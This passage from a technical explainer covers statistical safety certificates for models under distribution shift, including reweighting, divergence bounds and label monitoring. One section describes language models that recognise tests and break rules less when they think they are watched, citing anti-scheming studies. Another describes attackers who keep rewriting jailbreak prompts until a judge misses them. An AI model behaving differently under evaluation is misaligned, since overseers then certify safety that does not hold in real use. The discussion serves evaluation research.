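Dependence between test samples can make a certificate wrong even before deployment. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails in tunnels, which take up 5 per cent of driving time. A tunnel lasts 1,000 video frames on average, and the stretches between tunnels average 19,000. If a tester checks 299 consecutive frames from a random moment, the chance of seeing no failure is about 94 per cent (assuming that a tunnel is equally likely to begin at any frame outside one). The tester would then certify a violation probability of at most 1 per cent, although the true figure is 5 per cent.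 If the 299 frames were chosen independently, the chance of seeing no failure would be about one in five million.

Shuffling the frames doesn't help, because they still come from ten seconds of one drive. A tester could instead take one frame from each of 299 independently chosen drives.

Lindemann and colleagues note that conformal prediction only needs scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a detector fails on half of the frames on rainy days and never on dry ones. A tester picks one day at random and draws 299 random frames from it. These frames and one more from the same day are exchangeable, so a conformal guarantee covers the extra frame. If the day was dry, the tester can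 also certify a failure rate of at most 1 per cent for that day. But the rate over all days is 25 per cent. Because half of all days are dry, a tester who extends the claim to all days will issue a false certificate half the time, whatever δ it states.

### Inputs that respond to the model

Once a model is in use, people can find inputs that make it fail and use them again. Suppose one prompt in a billion in the test distribution makes a language model give an answer it should refuse. A million test draws would miss this prompt 99.9 per cent of the time, and its effect on the violation probability would be negligible. If users share the prompt until it makes up 2 per cent of requests, its density ratio is 20 million and the violation probability rises by about 2 percentage points.

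A certificate can still hold when the inputs are hostile. Lamb and colleagues point out that independent sampling restricts how the examples relate to one another, not what they contain. Their certificates for Egida, for example, cover new attempts to trick a model if they come from the same distribution, but not an attacker who sees which attempts the judge catches and rewrites those until they succeed. Such an attacker can send only inputs that cause violations. If a fraction a of the traffic comes from such attackers and the rest still follows the test distribution, the violation probability can be as high as (1 − a)ε + a.

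A model's own actions can also change its inputs. A tester might certify a steering network on images recorded while people were driving. When the network drives, a small error takes the car slightly off its line, and the next image shows a view that careful drivers rarely produced. The network may make a larger error on that image, which takes the car further off its line. The recordings do not represent these new images because the images depend on how the network steers, even though nobody chose them to make it fail.

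### A model that is no longer the one tested

An update replaces the tested function with a new one. The new version's violation probability is at most the old version's plus the probability that the new version fails where the old one passed. If an update changes the output for 0.5 per cent of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution, a certified bound of 1 per cent for the old version gives a bound of 1.5 per cent for the new one. An update may change far more outputs than that, even if it improves average accuracy.

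Memory has the same effect without an update. If an assistant keeps notes between sessions, its input is the prompt together with the notes. Chaudhary and colleagues' Lumos programs restart from the same state, so every draw starts with empty notes. If a tester does this and real users nearly always have notes, the two input distributions hardly overlap and TV is close to 1. To certify such an assistant, the tester has to draw the notes at random too, from a distribution that resembles real use.

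The function being certified can also depend on the computer that runs it. Clarke and Stellato's stopping rule cut solving time by more than 60 per cent while guaranteeing, with 95 per cent probability, a solution within 0.1 per cent of the best. They assume that the problem and the elapsed time determine what the solver has found so far, which is approximately true if the hardware stays the same. On a faster machine, the solver reaches a different state after the same number of seconds, so the guarantee no longer applies to a threshold calibrated on the old one.

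### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Suppose a model detects 99 per cent of test prompts and never classifies a real request as a test. It follows the rules whenever it detects a test and breaks them 20 per cent of the time otherwise. Its violation probability is then 0.2 per cent in the test and 20 per cent in use. The tester can correctly certify that the violation probability is below 1 per cent under the sampling distribution, and more draws from that distribution would strengthen the certificate without revealing the higher probability in use.

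This is a covariate shift with a TV of at least 0.99. More generally, if a model classifies a share t of test prompts and a share f of real prompts as tests, TV is at least t − f, because TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With the weaker camera noise, a large TV was mostly harmless because there was no reason to expect the classifier's output to depend on the total amount of noise. Here the model's behaviour depends on the same features that separate the two distributions, so the TV bound is no longer especially loose.

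Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI encountered this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two of OpenAI's models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore be absent in real use, and the test figures don't show how much.

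Later evidence supports this. At the end of the same month, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's output expressed suspicion of being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

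Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because a model can recognise one without writing that down. A tester can make tests more like real use by drawing prompts from it and keeping the same tools and surroundings. If the test prompts and the real ones had the same distribution, no model could tell them apart better than by chance.

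## Repairing or renewing a certificate after a change in inputs

When deployment inputs stop matching the sampled ones, the certifier can sometimes repair the old certificate instead of making a new one. How much of it she can keep depends on what she knows about the change. She may know how much more or less common each input has become, or only a limit on the size of the change. She may have deployment inputs without their correct answers, or receive the answers later.

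### Reweighting the old sample

The density ratio w(x) is the probability density of an input x in deployment divided by its density in the test. A certifier who knows this ratio can estimate the deployment violation probability from the old N draws by counting each failure w(x) times:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ), summing over the draws that failed.

The weights cancel the difference between the two distributions, so the estimate is correct on average. This holds only if every deployment input could also have occurred in the test and the correct answer for each input has not changed.

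In the CLINC data, unsupported requests rise from 6.25 to 18.18 per cent of traffic, so each unsupported request gets a weight of 2.91 (18.18/6.25) and each supported one 0.87 (81.82/93.75). Suppose the old sample contains 100 unsupported requests with 6 failures and 1,500 supported ones with 3 failures. The raw failure rate is 9/1,600, or 0.56 per cent. The weighted estimate is (6 × 2.91 + 3 × 0.87)/1,600, or 1.25 per cent.

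Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. The usual measure of the loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 1,290 in the example. This rule of thumb ignores which draws failed. Most failures are unsupported requests, which have the larger weight, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 600 fresh draws. Using 1,290 as the sample size in the Clopper–Pearson formula would give a bound that is too low to trust.

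*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) obtains a valid bound by rejection sampling. The method keeps each old draw with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest weight. The remaining draws are independent samples from the deployment distribution, so the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound applies to them. In the example, all 100 unsupported requests and about 450 of the supported ones remain. If 7 of these 550 are failures, the 95 per cent upper bound is 2.4 per cent. Multiplying the raw sample's bound by b gives 2.8 per cent.

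On average, N/b draws remain. If one rare group becomes 50 times as common, rejection sampling discards 98 per cent of the sample.

### The error that estimated weights add

The certifier rarely knows the density ratio, and commonly estimates it by training a classifier on equal numbers of test and deployment inputs to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an input probability s of being a test input, the estimated weight is (1 − s)/s.

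Park and colleagues use the classifier only to sort inputs into ten bins, rather than relying on these weights directly. They count the test and deployment inputs in each bin and use the counts to compute an interval for each weight. The final bound assumes the worst case, in which every failure has the highest weight in its interval and every pass has the lowest. The chance that some interval misses the true weight adds to δ.

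In the CLINC example, this error is small. Suppose the certifier knows only that 91 of 500 random deployment requests were unsupported. With 97.5 per cent confidence, the unsupported share is then at most 21.9 per cent. Using this upper limit raises the weighted estimate from 1.25 to 1.47 per cent, and the chance that the limit is wrong adds 0.025 to δ. The estimate changes little because there are only two groups and the certifier knows what they are. When only the shares of the classes change, *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) likewise needs just one weight per class.

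For photographs, nobody knows in advance which groups matter. Park and colleagues assume that the densities vary little within each bin, and they allow for some variation with a parameter set to 0.001. Many other values worked in their experiments, but they leave a rigorous way of choosing the value to future work. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption that has not been confirmed with data.

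They tested the method on prediction sets for images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. The sets are lists of labels that should contain the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time. They calibrated the sets on 50,000 images from all six styles, with δ = 10⁻⁵, then deployed them on one style at a time.

| Deployment images | Correction | Sets without the correct label | Average labels per set |
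|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | None | 14.2 per cent | 13 |
| Sketches | Weights with intervals | 7.8 per cent | 40 |
| Sketches | Tolerance divided by b | 2.0 per cent | 142 |
| Infographics | None | 36.3 per cent | 36 |
| Infographics | Weights with intervals | 7.8 per cent | 216 |
| Infographics | Tolerance divided by b | 0 per cent | 345 |

Reweighting restored the guarantee for infographics, but a list of 216 of the 345 labels is hardly useful. The network misclassifies 71 per cent of infographics, and correcting the certificate cannot lower that error rate.

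Priye and colleagues found the same trade-off on CLINC. With unsupported requests at 30 per cent of traffic, exact reweighting by rejection sampling raised precision on the answered requests from 75.3 to 93.5 per cent, above the 90 per cent target. However, the system answered only 45.5 per cent of requests. Part of the drop in answered requests is probably desirable, since the assistant should decline requests it doesn't support. The rest comes from the smaller calibration sample, because b is probably about 4.8 and so only about a fifth of the examples remain.

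With weights estimated by a classifier, the system answered 68.7 per cent of requests at a precision of 86.7 per cent. It answered more requests than it did with exact weights, but its precision was below the 90 per cent target.

### A bound for every shift up to a given size

Sometimes the certifier knows only that the shift is no larger than some limit. She can then certify against every distribution within that limit, an approach called distributionally robust. For a pass-or-fail property, the violation set has probability v in the test and some unknown probability q in deployment. Merging all failing inputs into one outcome and all passing inputs into another cannot increase the distance between the two distributions. So the distance between the resulting two-outcome distributions, which have failure probabilities v and q, must also be within the limit. The robust bound is the largest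 q that satisfies this.

This works for every f-divergence, a distance that averages some convex function of the density ratio. Examples include total variation (TV), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the chi-squared divergence and the squared Hellinger distance. The table shows several limits applied to the same CLINC change, for a violation probability certified at 1 per cent.

| What the certifier knows | Its value for this shift | Bound in deployment |
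|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.119 | 12.9 per cent |
| Hellinger distance | 0.133 | 8.1 per cent |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.083 | 7.2 per cent |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.243 | 5.9 per cent |
| Largest density ratio | 2.91 | 2.9 per cent |

All five bounds hold for the same change in traffic. TV gives the weakest bound because it allows a rare event to become any number of times more common, as long as the total increase is small. The distances lower in the table penalise large ratios more heavily.

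Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, whose square is 1 minus the sum (or integral) of √(pq) over all inputs, where p and q are the two densities. They treat √p and √q as vectors of length 1, so that the distance becomes an angle θ with cos θ = 1 − ρ², where ρ is the limit on the distance. If v = sin²a, their formula for classification errors simplifies to

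q ≤ sin²(a + θ), as long as a + θ is at most 90 degrees.

For the CLINC shift, a is 5.7 degrees and θ is 10.8 degrees, which gives the 8.1 per cent in the table. Since the bound rises with v, the certifier can use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound in place of v and keep the same δ. The method treats the model as a black box. Weber and colleagues used it on EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, and reported the first non-vacuous certificates of this type for ImageNet.

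One of their experiments comes close to the worst case. They trained a classifier on digits whose colour identified the class, then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. The classifier relied on colour, so it was right on the original digits and wrong on the swapped ones. If a fraction γ of the digits keeps the original colours, the error rate is 1 − γ, and the formula with v = 0 gives the same value. When they instead changed the mix of classes at random, 100,000 times, the observed errors stayed well inside the bounds, because the certificate covers every shift of a given size, including one that favours the inputs on which the model fails.

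Someone still has to supply ρ, the limit on the Hellinger distance, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating this distance from data remains largely an open problem. A limit is easier to defend when it comes from knowledge of the process, such as a known cap on the share of traffic from a new source.

### Robust thresholds and scenario programs

A certifier who wants a failure rate of at most ε in deployment can run the same calculation backwards to find the stricter tolerance ε′ whose robust bound is ε, then certify ε′ on the old distribution. For example, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence may be up to 0.01, guaranteeing 5 per cent requires certifying 2.5 per cent. At δ = 0.05, this raises the zero-failure sample from 59 draws to 119.

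Robust conformal prediction chooses its threshold in this way, and Lindemann and colleagues describe it as a method for small shifts. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) applies the idea to a simulator. It computes a tube around simulated trajectories that contains a real trajectory with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the real system's distribution is within a given f-divergence of the simulator's. Clarke and Stellato prove that a shift of at most ρ in total variation lowers their stopping rule's success probability by at most ρ, so calibrating for 97 per cent keeps that probability at 95 per cent or more under a shift of 0.02.

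*Parametric Scenario Optimization under Limited Data* (Lam and Li, 2019) applies the correction to scenario programs. If the deployment distribution may have shifted by up to 0.1 in Hellinger distance, a tolerance of 0.1 must be tightened to an ε′ of 0.032. Fitting a circle to two outputs at δ = 10⁻⁵ then takes 508 samples instead of 159.

Lam and Li developed this for engineers who have too little real data to run a scenario program but know the type of distribution, such as a Gaussian with unknown mean. The engineer estimates the parameters, builds a set of distributions that contains the true one with high confidence, and draws as many simulated samples as the stricter tolerance requires. The risk that the set misses the true distribution is added to the scenario program's δ. Lam and Li also show that simulating from a more spread-out mixture can take fewer samples than simulating from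 the fitted distribution, because the mixture covers the other candidates better.

### When every input moves a little

If a new camera makes every photograph slightly brighter, the distributions of old and new images may not overlap at all. TV and the Hellinger distance are then both 1 and give no useful bound. The Wasserstein distance W suits this case because it measures the smallest average distance the test inputs must move to match the distribution of deployment inputs.

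A small movement can still turn a pass into a failure, so the certifier also needs a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast the safety score can change. If inputs with a score below zero fail, then for any distance t a deployment failure must come either from a test input with a score below Kt or from one that moved further than t. At most a fraction W/t of the probability can move that far, so

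deployment violation probability ≤ Pr(test score < Kt) + W/t.

With K = 5, W = 0.001 and t = 0.1, the certifier tests how often the score falls below 0.5 and adds one percentage point.

K is again the obstacle. Weber and colleagues point out that certificates based on loose estimates of it quickly become vacuous. In their comparison on small networks, the Hellinger bound was tighter than two Wasserstein bounds, which weakened as the networks grew. The test used Gaussian clouds that still overlapped after being shifted by a fixed amount, so the result may not carry over to the brighter photographs.

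### Testing unlabelled inputs first

A certifier with unlabelled deployment inputs can check whether the shift is harmless before relying on the old data. In testable learning with distribution shift, a framework from 2024, a learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It either rejects or returns a model. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, give the first efficient methods of this type for neural networks that predict numbers. The learner must meet two requirements:

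- **Soundness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, the model's deployment error is at most opt + λ + η. Here opt is the lowest training error in the family of networks, λ is the lowest joint error of any single network, as in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, and η is a small margin.
- **Completeness.** If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

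Error here means root-mean-square error. As in Ben-David and colleagues' proof, the trained model's deployment error exceeds that of the network used to define λ by at most the root-mean-square difference between the two models' outputs. The labelled data limit this difference on training inputs, and the test checks that it stays small on deployment inputs.

Suppose all the functions are multiples of a single number x. If the average of x² is 1 in training and 1.02 in deployment, the average squared difference between any two functions grows by 2 per cent, and the learner can accept. If the average of x² is 4 in deployment, that difference could quadruple, and the learner rejects. With many features, the test compares the average product of each pair of features in training and deployment. These averages determine the average squared difference between any two weighted sums of the features.

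Polynomials can approximate a network, even though the network itself is not a weighted sum of a few features. Listing every polynomial term would take too long, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues build a shorter list of features from the combined training and deployment samples.

The deployment inputs need not satisfy any assumptions. The training inputs must either be bounded and satisfy hypercontractivity, which prevents rare inputs from dominating the averages, or have tails that shrink faster than exponentially. Without such conditions, two samples from the same distribution might look different and fail the test. The correct outputs must also not be too extreme, even in deployment. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some such limit is necessary.

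The learner trains its own model by a form of polynomial regression, so the result does not certify a deployed network. The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and bounded inputs, but for general deep networks the bound on it is exponential in a quantity that doubles with every layer.

The guarantee also depends on λ, which is not measured. If the inputs stay the same but every correct answer changes, the learner must still accept to satisfy the completeness requirement, and the resulting error is counted in λ.

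### Waiting for labels

No method that uses only inputs can avoid this problem. Under a purely conditional shift, the deployment inputs have the same distribution as before, and so do the model's outputs, confidence scores and internal activations. A monitor based only on these will raise an alarm exactly as often as it would without a shift.

When Priye and colleagues simulated a 5 per cent conditional shift on CLINC, recalibrating on fresh labels brought precision to 91.3 per cent, but the system answered only 51.7 per cent of requests. With a 10 per cent shift, the procedure certified no threshold in any repetition, so the system answered nothing.

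It also takes time to detect a shift from labels. Priye and colleagues' monitor checks two signals at 40 points in time and has 5 per cent of traffic labelled. It detected a 2.5 per cent conditional shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3 per cent of cases.

Such shifts are hard to catch, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the error rate rises from 5 to 7.5 per cent, and the monitor divides a false-alarm risk of 0.1 among 80 checks. A single check then needs about 1,200 labels for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. With 5 per cent of traffic labelled, collecting those labels takes about 25,000 requests, during which the system makes about 600 more errors than it would have made at the old rate.

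The absence of an alarm is therefore not a certificate, and to renew one the certifier has to draw a random sample of recent requests, have people label them, and compute a new Clopper–Pearson bound. User complaints cannot replace this sample because they are not random. If she certifies an error rate of at most 1 per cent every week and wants a 95 per cent chance that no certificate in a year is false, she needs 692 clean labels each week instead of the 299 that a single certificate needs. Each certificate still describes only the week from which she drew its sample.

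Lindemann and colleagues also describe adaptive conformal methods, which adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive. These methods can follow a changing stream of data, but their guarantees are weaker and apply over the long run, so a system could fail often for a month and still meet its target.

### Choosing a remedy

Widening the bound is the quickest remedy, and a reasonable one if the application can tolerate the larger figure.

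Narrowing the permitted inputs works better than reweighting when part of the traffic is new. If 5 per cent of requests arrive in a language absent from the test, reweighting cannot help, but a language filter can block them. Suppose the filter misses one in fifty of these requests and blocks no others. If the other requests still follow the test distribution, the violation probability among admitted requests is at most 1.1 per cent, even if the model fails on every request the filter misses.

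The certifier can also plan for a change by sampling from a wider range of conditions at the start. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) studies robot policies that may abstain, with a limit of 5 per cent on violations. The median violation rate was 2.7 per cent within the calibrated conditions, but it was 5.4 per cent at a noise level of 0.21, just above the calibrated range, and 11.2 per cent at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating on noise up to 0.20 for robots expected to encounter noise of at most 0.15.

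Sampling several environments equally has a similar benefit. If half the test drives are in rain and half in dry weather, any other mixture of the two has a density ratio of at most 2 relative to the test mixture. Certifying a failure rate of at most 0.5 per cent on the even mixture takes 598 draws without a failure at δ = 0.05, and it guarantees a rate of at most 1 per cent for any proportion of rainy drives.

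A system can reduce errors by abstaining, without any improvement in the model, and a system that declines every request makes no errors. The certifier should therefore report the share of requests answered alongside the precision. The decision to abstain can also use unlabelled inputs. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, report that a monitor of this type cut errors by 28 per cent. They also construct two models that behave identically on every input from the certification distribution but differently when a previously absent feature appears, so no number of samples from that distribution can distinguish them.

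A new labelled sample from deployment handles all these changes, as long as the new conditions last. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the certificate requires 299 draws with no failures, and it assumes nothing about how the inputs or the correct answers changed. If people can label 299 requests in a few days, the certifier should draw the new sample and use a wider bound, a filter or abstention only until the labels arrive.
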